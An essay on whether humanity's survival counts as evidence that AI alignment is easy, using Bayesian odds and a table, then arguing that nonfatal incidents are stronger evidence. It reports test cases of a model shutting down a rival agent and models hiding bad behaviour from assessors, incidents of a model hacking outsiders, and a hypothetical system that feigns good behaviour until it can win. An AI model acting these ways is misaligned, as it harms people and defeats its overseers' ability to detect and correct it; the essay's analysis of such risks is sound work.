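Let e be the chance that at least one system has been able to kill everyone. Suppose such a system would do so 90 percent of the time if alignment is hard and 1 percent of the time if it is easy. The evidence from survival is then:

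P(survival given easy) / P(survival given hard) = (1 − 0.01e) / (1 − 0.9e)

For someone who begins by giving easy alignment a 10 percent chance, and who counts survival as ordinary evidence, the results are:

| Chance that a system could have killed everyone | Odds of easy alignment multiplied by | Chance that alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10% |
| 1% | 1.009 | 10.1% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 17% |
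| 100% | 9.9 | 52% |

Whether survival counts as evidence makes almost no difference in the first two rows. A believer in quantum immortality who doesn't count it as evidence will stay at 10 percent, and everyone else will end up very close to that.

The best available assessment puts us near the top of the table. Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. METR examined this judgment in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of their training or the safeguards around them.

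METR also criticized Anthropic's methods and wasn't confident that they would detect a higher risk if one existed. So the true value of e is uncertain, but METR's reason for thinking the risk is low is also a reason to think our survival is weak evidence about alignment.

### Evidence that everyone lives to see

When an AI system deceives a tester or breaks into a computer, everyone usually survives, just as they would have if it had behaved well. Selection for surviving observers therefore doesn't hide either outcome, so people who disagree about quantum immortality or the anthropic shadow can draw the same conclusion from what they see. Tegmark and Bostrom sought the same advantage when they used the ages of planets as evidence instead of Earth's survival.

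Such evidence can also be far stronger. If a serious but nonfatal incident has an 80 percent chance of happening in a given year when alignment is hard, and a 20 percent chance when it is easy, then one incident multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by 4. If the chance of a system being able to kill everyone were 1 percent a year, as in the second row of the table, it would take about 155 years of survival to cancel that incident.

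In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as the Japanese technology site ITmedia reported. Humanity's survival in the six months since the previous rating would, on its own, have been a slight reason to lower it, but the rating rose largely because of what the models did in tests. In one experiment, where several AI agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, a model called Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. Models also hid bad behavior from the people assessing them. Anthropic had designed these tests to bring out dangerous tendencies, so they don't show how often the models would act this way in ordinary use.

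People still have to interpret incidents. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a critic's list of complaints about the company, including one about incidents in which its model Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that the best explanation was a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. The incidents are weak evidence about how hard alignment is if any model would have done the same with those settings, but much stronger evidence if a well-aligned model would have stopped. Nobody can rerun the Cold War, but investigators can rerun the model with different settings to try to find out which is true.

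A lack of incidents can mislead too. In November 2026 Anthropic warned that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. For example, a one-question test would miss a model that handles the first message in a conversation well but gives harmful information by the fifth.

The hardest case would be a system that behaves well while it is weak and turns on people only once it is sure of winning. There might be few incidents before that point, and surviving until then would not be evidence of safety either. In the example above, surviving a year after that point, alongside a system that could certainly kill everyone, would raise the chance of easy alignment from 10 to 52 percent. But under the same assumptions, humanity would have had an 81 percent chance of not surviving that year.
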